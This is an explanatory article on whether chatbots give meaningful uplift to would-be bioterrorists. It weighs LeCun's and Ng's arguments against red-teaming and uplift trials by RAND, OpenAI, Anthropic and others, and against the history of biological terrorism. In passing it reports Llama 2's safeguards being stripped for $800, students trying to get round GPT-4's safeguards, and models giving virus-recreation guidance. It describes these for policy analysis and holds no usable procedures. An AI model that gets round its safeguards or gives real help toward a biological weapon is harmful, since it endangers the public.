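# Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng on AI, biological weapons and regulatory capture

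## What LeCun and Ng said about AI and biological weapons

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known AI researchers, argued in 2023 and 2024 that chatbots give little help to anyone who wants to build a biological weapon, and that inflated fear of AI could lead to laws that shield large companies from competition. They were answering AI executives, biosecurity specialists and campaigners who had begun to tell the US Senate the opposite. The dispute mattered because lawmakers in Washington and California were deciding whether to impose legal duties on developers of the most capable models, including developers who give their models away.

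LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he received his doctorate in 1987, worked at AT&T Bell Labs on convolutional neural networks (which became the dominant way for computers to interpret images), and joined Facebook in 2013, where he built the company's AI research division. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both came to fear AI far more than he did. Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, and the online course company Coursera. By 2023 he was running DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI to a mass audience, and AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies.

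A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama, is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and answers questions in words. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is the product people use to talk to an LLM. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. LeCun and Ng usually call such models "open source". Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. If a novice with a chatbot gets no further than a novice with a search engine, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's answers look alarming. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that covers them to their own advantage, often against smaller rivals.

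### The warnings they were answering

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI "could empower a much larger set of actors to misuse biology". According to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that some steps in making a bioweapon involve knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that the scarcity of this expertise helps keep the public safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it. The tools of mid-2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that the systems he expected in two to three years would fill in all of them. He asked for new models to be required to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties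 and government security experts.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also testified that day. He wanted to require companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company cannot withdraw an open model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Bengio, the third witness, was asked about election disinformation and suggested that governments act to stop further releases of large pretrained models.

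Meta faced the charge on 13 September 2023, at a closed meeting of senators and technology executives that Senator Chuck Schumer had convened. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, said his team had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 in a few hours for $800, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Press Herald, attributed its account of the exchange to two unnamed people familiar with the meeting. Later press accounts identified the weapon as anthrax and reported that Harris rejected Zuckerberg's reply, saying the model gave more detail and guidance than online sources do.

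That short quarrel was already about uplift. Harris had shown that Llama 2 would answer, but not that its answers were correct or that a search would not have turned them up. On these accounts, Zuckerberg offered no evidence for his side either. His prepared speech, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), did not mention weapons. In it he defended open release on grounds of security, access and American leadership, said Meta's people were "not zealots about this", and promised to reconsider if systems ever came close to superintelligence.

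LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee six days later. He gave no views on bioweapons in his written testimony or in the spoken exchanges recorded in the committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The senators pressed him on elections, privacy, China and jobs. He did tell them that open LLMs had been around for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far", and he asked Congress not to regulate open source "out of existence".

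### Their statements, November 2023 to March 2024

In a post on X on 2 November 2023, LeCun wrote that an LLM can perhaps "save you a bit of time" compared with searching for bioweapon instructions on a search engine, but he asked whether the reader knew how to do "the hard lab work that's required". DailyAI (2024), an AI news site, reproduced the post and presented it as a criticism of a report on AI and biological attacks that the think tank RAND had issued in October 2023.

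Ng made his case to the Senate on 6 December 2023, at the eighth of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forums, which dealt with catastrophic risk. According to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, the other participants included Bengio, Russell, senior people from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng compared making a bioweapon to winning an Olympic medal. ChatGPT can advise people to find a good coach, pick the right sport and train hard, he argued, but winning a medal is still very hard. AI could likewise offer suggestions to a would-be bioterrorist, but the laboratory work, the experiments and the many steps needed to make and spread a weapon would remain very difficult. Ng added that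 he had asked biologists, most of whom "seem to think that even with AI, creating a bioweapon is hard".

The last point is weak evidence. Ng gave no names or numbers, and a task can be hard with AI but still much easier than without it. The Olympic comparison also has a weakness, because athletes win medals by beating everyone else, so advice that reaches all of them helps none of them win. An attacker only has to meet a fixed threshold.

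Ng (2023) went into more detail the following week in a letter to DeepLearning.AI's readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He dismissed the idea that AI might wipe people out by accident and named deliberate misuse as the main doomsday risk that deserves more study. He was sure that generative AI "would make building a bioweapon more efficient", as a search engine or a word processor would, but he had not seen evidence of a huge effect on the whole process, from planning through experiment and manufacture to the attack itself. To explain why help with one part might matter little, he used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a system gains when one part of it gets faster. If one step takes up a fraction *p* of the total effort and a tool makes that step *s* times faster, the remaining effort is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the original. In Ng's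 example *p* is 10%, so even an infinitely fast tool leaves 90% of the work.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the attacker could have finished every step anyway, only more slowly. Amodei was worried about people who cannot finish at all because they lack some piece of knowledge. A tool that supplies the missing piece may make success possible for them, even if that step is only a tenth of the labour. Ng allowed for something like this. He thought developers might have good reason to leave some data out of training sets if models proved able to reveal secrets or other "hard-to-get knowledge". He also thought it important to require companies that manufacture biological organisms to screen their customers more rigorously.

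LeCun returned to the subject in March 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman suggested judging LLMs by whether they make building a bioweapon any easier than a Google search would. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann LeCun*, LeCun answers that a growing number of studies suggest they do not (RAND and OpenAI had each published an experiment by then). He said an LLM "doesn't help you design or build a bioweapon" if you already have a search engine and a library. He added that building a weapon takes more than a list of instructions. Even with precise instructions for a rocket engine, he said, a team of 50 experienced engineers would still blow up a dozen engines before they got one to work. He said chemical and biological weapons require the same kind of real-world expertise, and "the LLM is not going to help you with" that.

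He also claimed that nobody, including states, has used bioweapons, because a government usually cannot protect its own people from them. That is wrong, because Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. His reasoning also applies better to governments than to the people Amodei had in mind, since a small group that does not mind dying or killing its own neighbours has much less reason to hold back.

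### The argument in numbered premises

Neither man set out his case as a formal argument. Put together, their statements come to roughly this:

1. The information that a chatbot could give an attacker is already available through search engines and libraries.
2. Information is not the barrier. Laboratory work is, and a chatbot cannot do it.
3. So present models add little to the risk of a biological attack.
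4. Those who say otherwise often gain from regulation, in market share, donations or attention.
5. So rules on AI models themselves, and above all on open models, are unjustified.

The availability of information and the difficulty of laboratory work each support the conclusion about risk independently. A chatbot adds nothing if attackers can already find everything they need to know, and even new information will not help them if they lack practical skill. A critic therefore has to show both that models supply something a search does not and that it helps with the practical work at which attackers fail.

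The conclusion in the third premise is about present models, while Amodei's warning was mostly about future ones. He agreed that the tools of 2023 were unreliable, but his forecast was for 2025 and 2026. Even if LeCun and Ng were right about the ChatGPT of 2023, that would not answer him unless they had reason to expect later models to do no better. LeCun thought he did, telling Fridman that LLMs do not really understand the physical world, cannot really reason and "certainly can't plan", and that these limits come from the way they learn. Ng made no comparable claim about the technology's limits, and proposed watching the drug industry for an early warning signal.

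The charge about motives doesn't settle whether chatbots give real uplift or whether laboratory work is the real barrier. A company can profit from a true warning, and a person with nothing to gain can be wrong about biology. Motives do affect how far to trust a claim that outsiders cannot check. Amodei gave the senators the conclusions of a six-month study without its data, so it was reasonable to ask what Anthropic stood to gain. It was just as reasonable to ask what Meta stood to gain, since its chief executive and chief scientist were defending the company's own release policy.

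A low estimate of the risk also doesn't settle what the law should be, since that depends on what harm a rule would do and what else it would prevent. Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can power machinery in a bioweapons laboratory whether they are small or large. He argued that governments should regulate biological products and weapons, not motors. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that keeping AI "under lock and key" for fear of terrorists would let a few companies control everyone's "information diet", and that he saw this concentration of power as a bigger danger than any other. Someone who agrees might oppose limits on open models even after conceding that they provide some uplift.

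### Where the usual summary goes too far

LeCun and Ng made milder claims about both chatbots and bioweapons warnings than the short version of their position, which is that chatbots add nothing and the warnings are a lobbying ploy.

LeCun granted in November 2023 that an LLM might save time. In March 2024 he went further, saying that the ease of getting information "doesn't really help you". The two remarks are compatible if the time saved never decides whether a project succeeds, but he gave no evidence for that assumption. He also accepted some limits on AI. He had told the Senate that open sourcing "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced", and had welcomed work with regulators on standards for red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Just before the bioweapons passage on the podcast, he told Fridman that there had to be "some limit" to what AI systems may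 produce.

Ng also accepted that AI would make the work more efficient, but he doubted that the gain was large. He thought the question was open enough to justify public funding, and he asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy and other agencies, and to require them to develop realistic risk scenarios and estimate the probability of each. For biological risks, he suggested involving the health and homeland security departments. He hoped that a better understanding of the steps to a bioweapon would lead to "reasonable regulations to choke off paths to this outcome". Five months before Ng's request, Amodei had also asked for money for NIST, to improve the science of testing models.

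Much of what Ng said about regulatory capture concerned broader fears about AI, not bioweapons. In his Senate statement, he accused large companies of hyping fear to "pull up the ladder" behind them, and said that non-profits and individuals had their own incentives, though he granted that some of the people who worry are sincere. He made these remarks after complaining about a public statement that had mentioned AI alongside nuclear war, and went on to reject the idea that AI could cause human extinction, writing "I just don't get it". He discussed bioweapons later in the statement and accused nobody there. In his letter the following week, he mentioned lobbying and regulatory capture soon after discussing bioweapons, but he was worried about the laws that Congress might pass. He did not suggest that biosecurity researchers were inventing the danger.

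## Whether a chatbot adds anything to a web search

LeCun and Ng start from the claim that a search engine or a library can already give attackers whatever a chatbot could tell them. When they began to argue this in late 2023, nobody had published a proper test of it. Researchers had asked chatbots dangerous questions and got worrying answers, but had not checked how well similar people would have done with a search engine alone.

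### Early experiments without a control group

Uplift is the difference a chatbot makes, so measuring it requires a control group that does the same task without one. Suppose 60% of people with a chatbot complete a task. The chatbot has helped a great deal if only 10% complete it with a search engine, but not at all if 60% do.

In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from late 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn complained that existing research had not compared chatbots with web searches. 1a3orn had checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper about the dangers of publishing the weights of highly capable models. Many led back to one classroom exercise, in which three groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers, but no group tried the same task with a search engine. In a newer paper, people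 with some training in biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with its safeguards removed. They found several, but not all, of the steps the researchers were looking for, and again nobody attempted the task without a model.

The researchers behind the Llama 2 paper answered that they had never said the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that an LLM makes it quicker to find and easier to understand. 1a3orn thought this argument was too weak, since someone could have said the same about Google when search engines were new. A reader of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a second posting of the essay, replied that small inconveniences put people off, so an LLM could raise the risk even if all its answers were already online. That objection is reasonable, and an experiment can test it. If convenience matters, people with a chatbot should get further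 in the same time than a control group with only web search.

Other readers pointed out that the policy paper had explicitly not called existing models too risky. Its recommendations were about future ones.

### Casagrande's evidence to the Senate

Rocco Casagrande, who took part in the same Senate forum as Ng on 6 December 2023, had spent much of that year testing models. Anthropic had first approached his consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to act as a red team. In *Written Statement*, Casagrande (2023) said his staff had written several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because an LLM's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and they answered a few critical questions correctly nearly every time.

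His staff also took more than a dozen questions and asked them 10,000 times of versions simulating the models of several months or a year earlier. The older versions did much worse. Casagrande told the senators that if he had run the study a year earlier, he would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that a year later, models that could truly help an attacker might be available. If he was right about the trend, a finding that today's chatbot adds nothing will soon be out of date.

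He acknowledged that his red-teaming had not shown an LLM to be a better source than a search engine or a library, and that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to find out. He had one early result, from an experiment that RAND had run with his firm. Teams with an LLM planned the operational side of an attack (everything apart from the science) significantly better than teams with only the internet, but did no better on the science. RAND's final figures did not support the operational finding.

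### RAND's planning exercise

RAND published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Twelve main teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two LLMs available in the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

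Eight judges, four for biology and four for security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined each plan's biological score *B* and operational score *O* into a viability score, the geometric mean √(*B* × *O*). One team with an LLM scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was √5.625, or about 2.37. The ordinary average would be 2.88. The geometric mean is lower than the average when the two scores differ, which suits this purpose because an attack needs both its biology and its operations to work.

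Mean viability was 3.52 for the teams with only the internet and 3.30 for those with an LLM. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least 0.22 about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). On operations alone, the teams with an LLM averaged 3.38 and the internet-only teams 3.06 (p = 0.41). One of the two models was associated with a larger operational gain of 0.88, but that was not significant either (p = 0.14). No team wrote a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

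The experiment had only four teams in one condition and eight in the other, so it could detect only large differences. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. The main teams' plans all scored between about 2 and 5, so a model could have improved a plan quite a lot without the result reaching statistical significance.

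The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. RAND added three teams with an LLM to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the second of which was the lowest score of all. The third team, whose members were highly skilled with LLMs, got the highest score, 5.24. This is weak evidence of uplift because, according to the chat logs and interviews, they had relied on careful reading of the scientific literature and not on the model. Their assessment was also easier, since only four judges marked their plan and there was no formal discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

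The chat logs in RAND's report are probably the best evidence for LeCun and Ng, better than the p-value. The researchers read all of the logs and found troubling answers, but nothing that gave a team a meaningful advantage over using the internet alone. One team said its model "just saves time", which is close to what LeCun had posted in November 2023.

The study is less useful as a defence of open-weight models. One of the LLMs refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, and RAND did not test any model without safeguards, which anyone can remove from an open-weight model. Mouton and colleagues also said they had not measured how far the models of 2023 were from being useful to attackers, so the next generation might be useful, or no model might ever be.

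### OpenAI's experiment and the quarrel over its statistics

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Casagrande co-wrote the study.

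On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make people faster or their answers more inventive. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one and spent some time trying to get round its safeguards. So the experts' larger gains could reflect their knowledge, the version they used or both.

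OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which guards against false alarms when researchers run many tests. Suppose researchers test a useless drug ten times independently and count any p-value below 0.05 as a success. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result needs a p-value below 0.005. It also makes real effects harder to detect. OpenAI made 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two groups). If it corrected for all of them, the threshold was 0.001.

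According to a footnote in the study, the difference would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy, and so had made no correction for multiple comparisons.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have relied on this test. He wrote that the correction is for researchers who search through many possible effects, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He added that failing to find a significant difference does not prove that there is none. He is right on both points, but choosing the simplest test after seeing the results can also produce a false positive. Marcus himself called for a larger follow-up with a single test fixed in advance.

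Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, against 1 of the 25 without it, which Marcus called a fourfold increase. But if the five high scores were distributed at random among the 50 experts, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coin tosses that come up the same way. Coin tosses are independent, but the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in one group could have raised its average on every task.

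With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance, the conventional target, of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). To detect a difference half that size, it would need about 100 people per group. Differences in success rates are even harder to detect. If 4% of people succeed with the internet alone, about a third or more would have to succeed with a model for a trial this small to be likely to detect the change. Doubling the number of people who can do something dangerous would matter a great deal, but this study would almost certainly not have detected it. OpenAI itself said the study could detect "only very large effect sizes".

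In *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, The Batch, the newsletter of Ng's company, announced that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search" and called the evidence "a welcome antidote" to the anxiety that "AI alarmists" had created. The article reported the scores accurately and said they were not significant, but it wrongly treated an inconclusive gain as no gain. OpenAI itself said that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". LeCun made the same mistake on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, when he said that studies suggested LLMs were no help.

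Matthew Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions, because they had tested planning and finding information but not making a weapon. He also criticised the scoring. In OpenAI's scheme, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if they got those right. In RAND's, two plans could get the same low mark for different reasons, and a model might have helped with only one of those problems.

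The OpenAI study did support LeCun and Ng on the availability of information. The company found more dangerous material online than it had expected, and concluded that methods and troubleshooting tips were "already just a quick internet search away". It thought limited access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back.

### Trials since 2025

Anthropic's trials for its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, had a different result from RAND's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, listed no comparable trial for any of the six other companies it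 reviewed, including Meta.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares such studies and gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using Claude made far fewer critical mistakes, and presents the result as an update to the null result of 2023.

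These effects are large, but the groups were tiny, and the comparison by Gupta and colleagues includes no statistical test of them. Anthropic also used newer models than RAND had and removed their safeguards, so the contrast does not show how much of the gain came from better models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judged that the existing evaluations, taken together, were not strong evidence that LLMs enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in putting stricter safeguards on Opus 4, because the evaluations made the danger plausible.

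Anthropic later tested people who already knew biology. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates who used the model did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 participants, people with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for the internet group. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

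The clearest evidence about novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). In their study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology answered questions and did computer exercises from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific or technical background and alternated between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task, either with LLMs or without them. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

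Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. It multiplied their odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet. The models on their own often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

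Novices with LLMs did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, people without a model scored 0.582 and people with one scored 0.534, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this made it a test of reading rather than of finding information. The result is hard to interpret, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, it bears on the first premise, because it suggests that a chatbot can help a great deal even when all the facts are public. A novice still has to know which facts matter and where to look for them.

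The study has weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and ten people gave most of the answers. Even so, its whole confidence interval lies well above no effect, whereas neither of the 2024 studies found a clear effect in either direction. However, it measures correct answers rather than the ability to produce a workable plan, let alone a weapon. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that tests of knowledge may overstate how much models help with laboratory work.

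Amazon's study, the largest planning trial so far, found much less. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with at most limited training in the relevant science to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biology part had 139 participants: 45 worked without a model, 49 worked with an unreleased model, and 45 wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it. The first session lasted six hours and the revision session four. Experts then marked the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

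An improvement counted as material only if it remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounted to at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The model met that standard for radiological attacks but not for biological ones, where the researchers saw the least cause for concern. This is the best recent evidence for LeCun and Ng, and it comes from groups about twice the size of OpenAI's. But it covers only one model and uses a demanding definition of uplift, which a model that improved new plans but not revised ones would not have met.

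A trial from November 2026 also lacked a control group using a search engine. Before the release of a new model called Beam, its developers gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan using only Beam or only Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, though it warns of the small sample and an outlier. Comparing a new model with one that people can already use is a sensible way to judge what its release would add, but this trial could not measure what either model adds to a search engine.

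## Whether the difficulty of laboratory work removes the danger

LeCun and Ng both thought a would-be bioterrorist would fail when trying to carry out a plan. Ng made this point with his Olympic coach and LeCun with his rocket engineers. This is the stronger half of their case, because it could be right even if a chatbot's advice were perfect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise treats information as only one part of what an attack requires, since nobody is harmed until someone has physically made and released something.

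The barrier they had in mind is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote in 1945 about local knowledge that buyers and sellers act on but often cannot put into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists depend on learned practices and traditions as well as on explicit methods.

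### The record of biological terrorism

Biological attacks by terrorists are very rare. RAND's (2024) report on its planning exercise cites the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 attacks over about 50 years. The report gives this share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent. Someone probably printed the proportion, 0.00017, as a percentage. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in all, and the median attack killed nobody.

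The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the most serious known attempt at bioterrorism. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult released the biological agents it had made several times in the early 1990s, apparently without harming anyone. It then turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people had claimed.

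Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study for which researchers interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row. He thought tacit knowledge partly explained the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said a trained person can follow a recipe with chemicals, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". The head of the biological programme was a scientist from a neighbouring field who had studied viruses and lacked that experience.

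But Aum was also careless. It released one of its products even though mice had shown no ill effects from it. Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain, and that its bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. Later groups might be less inept. But he also thinks Aum would probably have failed at a later stage if it had got past the earlier ones.

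The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, suggest that Aum lacked the necessary skill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories, had sent them. Terrorists usually choose easy, reliable methods. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, the national security analyst Peter Bergen points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed about ten times as many people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 as the anthrax letters did.

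Bergen's observation makes the statistics harder to interpret. Biological attacks may be rare because people try and fail, or because few people try when guns are available. If the difficulty puts people off, a tool that makes the work easier, or only makes it look easier, could lead more people to try. And 36 mostly harmless attacks provide very little evidence about the chance of one that starts a pandemic, which is what worries biosecurity researchers most.

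### What the barrier consists of

Laboratory work requires at least three things: hand skills, equipment and materials, and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. A chatbot cannot supply the first two, but it might help with the third, because much of the knowledge involved can be put into words.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates how long such skills take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a whole procedure in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. The scientists argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so people should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection.

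The scientists base these estimates on their own experience, about 60 years combined, and cite the large numbers of students who learn laboratory work as support. But most students have teachers, working equipment and classmates who have already made the same mistakes. Someone working in secret has none of these. A chatbot could provide some of the teaching, which is why the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks models can partly replace knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain.

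Robots can also do some of the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes three experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. This helps only people who have such a robot, so a lone attacker would need the equipment instead of the skill. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups that can pool skills and facilities to benefit more from a model's advice than individuals would.

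### RAND's case against the barrier

A year after its null result, RAND published a paper that rejected the second premise. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. In their view, what people call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate abilities, most of which someone can describe in words. Once someone has described an ability, a model can pass that knowledge on.

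Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from the internet, solved problems as they arose and wrote down what he did. They consider his chemistry more complex than the routine handling of animal viruses. They listed "elements of success" for such technical projects and then questioned three models from 2024: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on recreating a live virus from synthetic DNA.

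If Brent and McKelvey are right about Llama, Meta had already given away a model with this ability while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they warned that it might already be too late for better tests to make much difference.

However, the paper shows only that the models could describe the work. The two researchers held the conversations themselves, knew what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. They had no control group of people using a search engine, and no novices tried to follow the guidance in a laboratory. So the paper cannot show uplift, for the same reason that the early red-teaming of 2023 could not.

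Breivik's case counts against the claim that practical work stops amateurs, but he built his bomb without an LLM, so it also supports LeCun's claim that the internet already provides enough information. His bomb-making was chemistry, so Danzig's distinction between recipes and living organisms applies to him. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto advocated biological weapons, but that no evidence has emerged that he could make one. One amateur's success is also little evidence of how many fail. Bergen lists several extremists who tried to produce a plant toxin, none of whom used it as a weapon.

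### Can models work out what went wrong?

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure models' practical laboratory knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and why experiments fail. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the published results, the best model at the time got 43.8% right, and expert virologists got 22.1% on questions within their own specialities.

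Newer models also do well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam, released in November 2026, among the highest scorers, but it also says that the test does not measure whether anyone can carry out the work, or how much a model improves a person's performance in the laboratory. The experts' low scores show how hard the questions are, but a model that outscores them still cannot run experiments as they can. The models' scores do undermine the idea that text cannot convey how to troubleshoot experiments.

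Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. The agents were given the evidence available at the time and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the marking criteria, with 95% intervals of roughly 33% to 49%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

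The marking may be a little harsh, since it rewards matching what the laboratory did, and another choice might have worked. Even so, a novice who depends on a model for judgement would not know which hint to give it.

### Novices in real laboratories

Two groups of researchers have put novices in a laboratory and compared those who had an AI model with those who had only the internet. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran the smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and reported it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees who had never done laboratory biology and gave them a standard three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet.

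Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. If the model had made no difference, at least three of the four first-time successes would have been in its group about 26% of the time by chance. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. In an earlier version of the setup, a ChatGPT model with vision and voice repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

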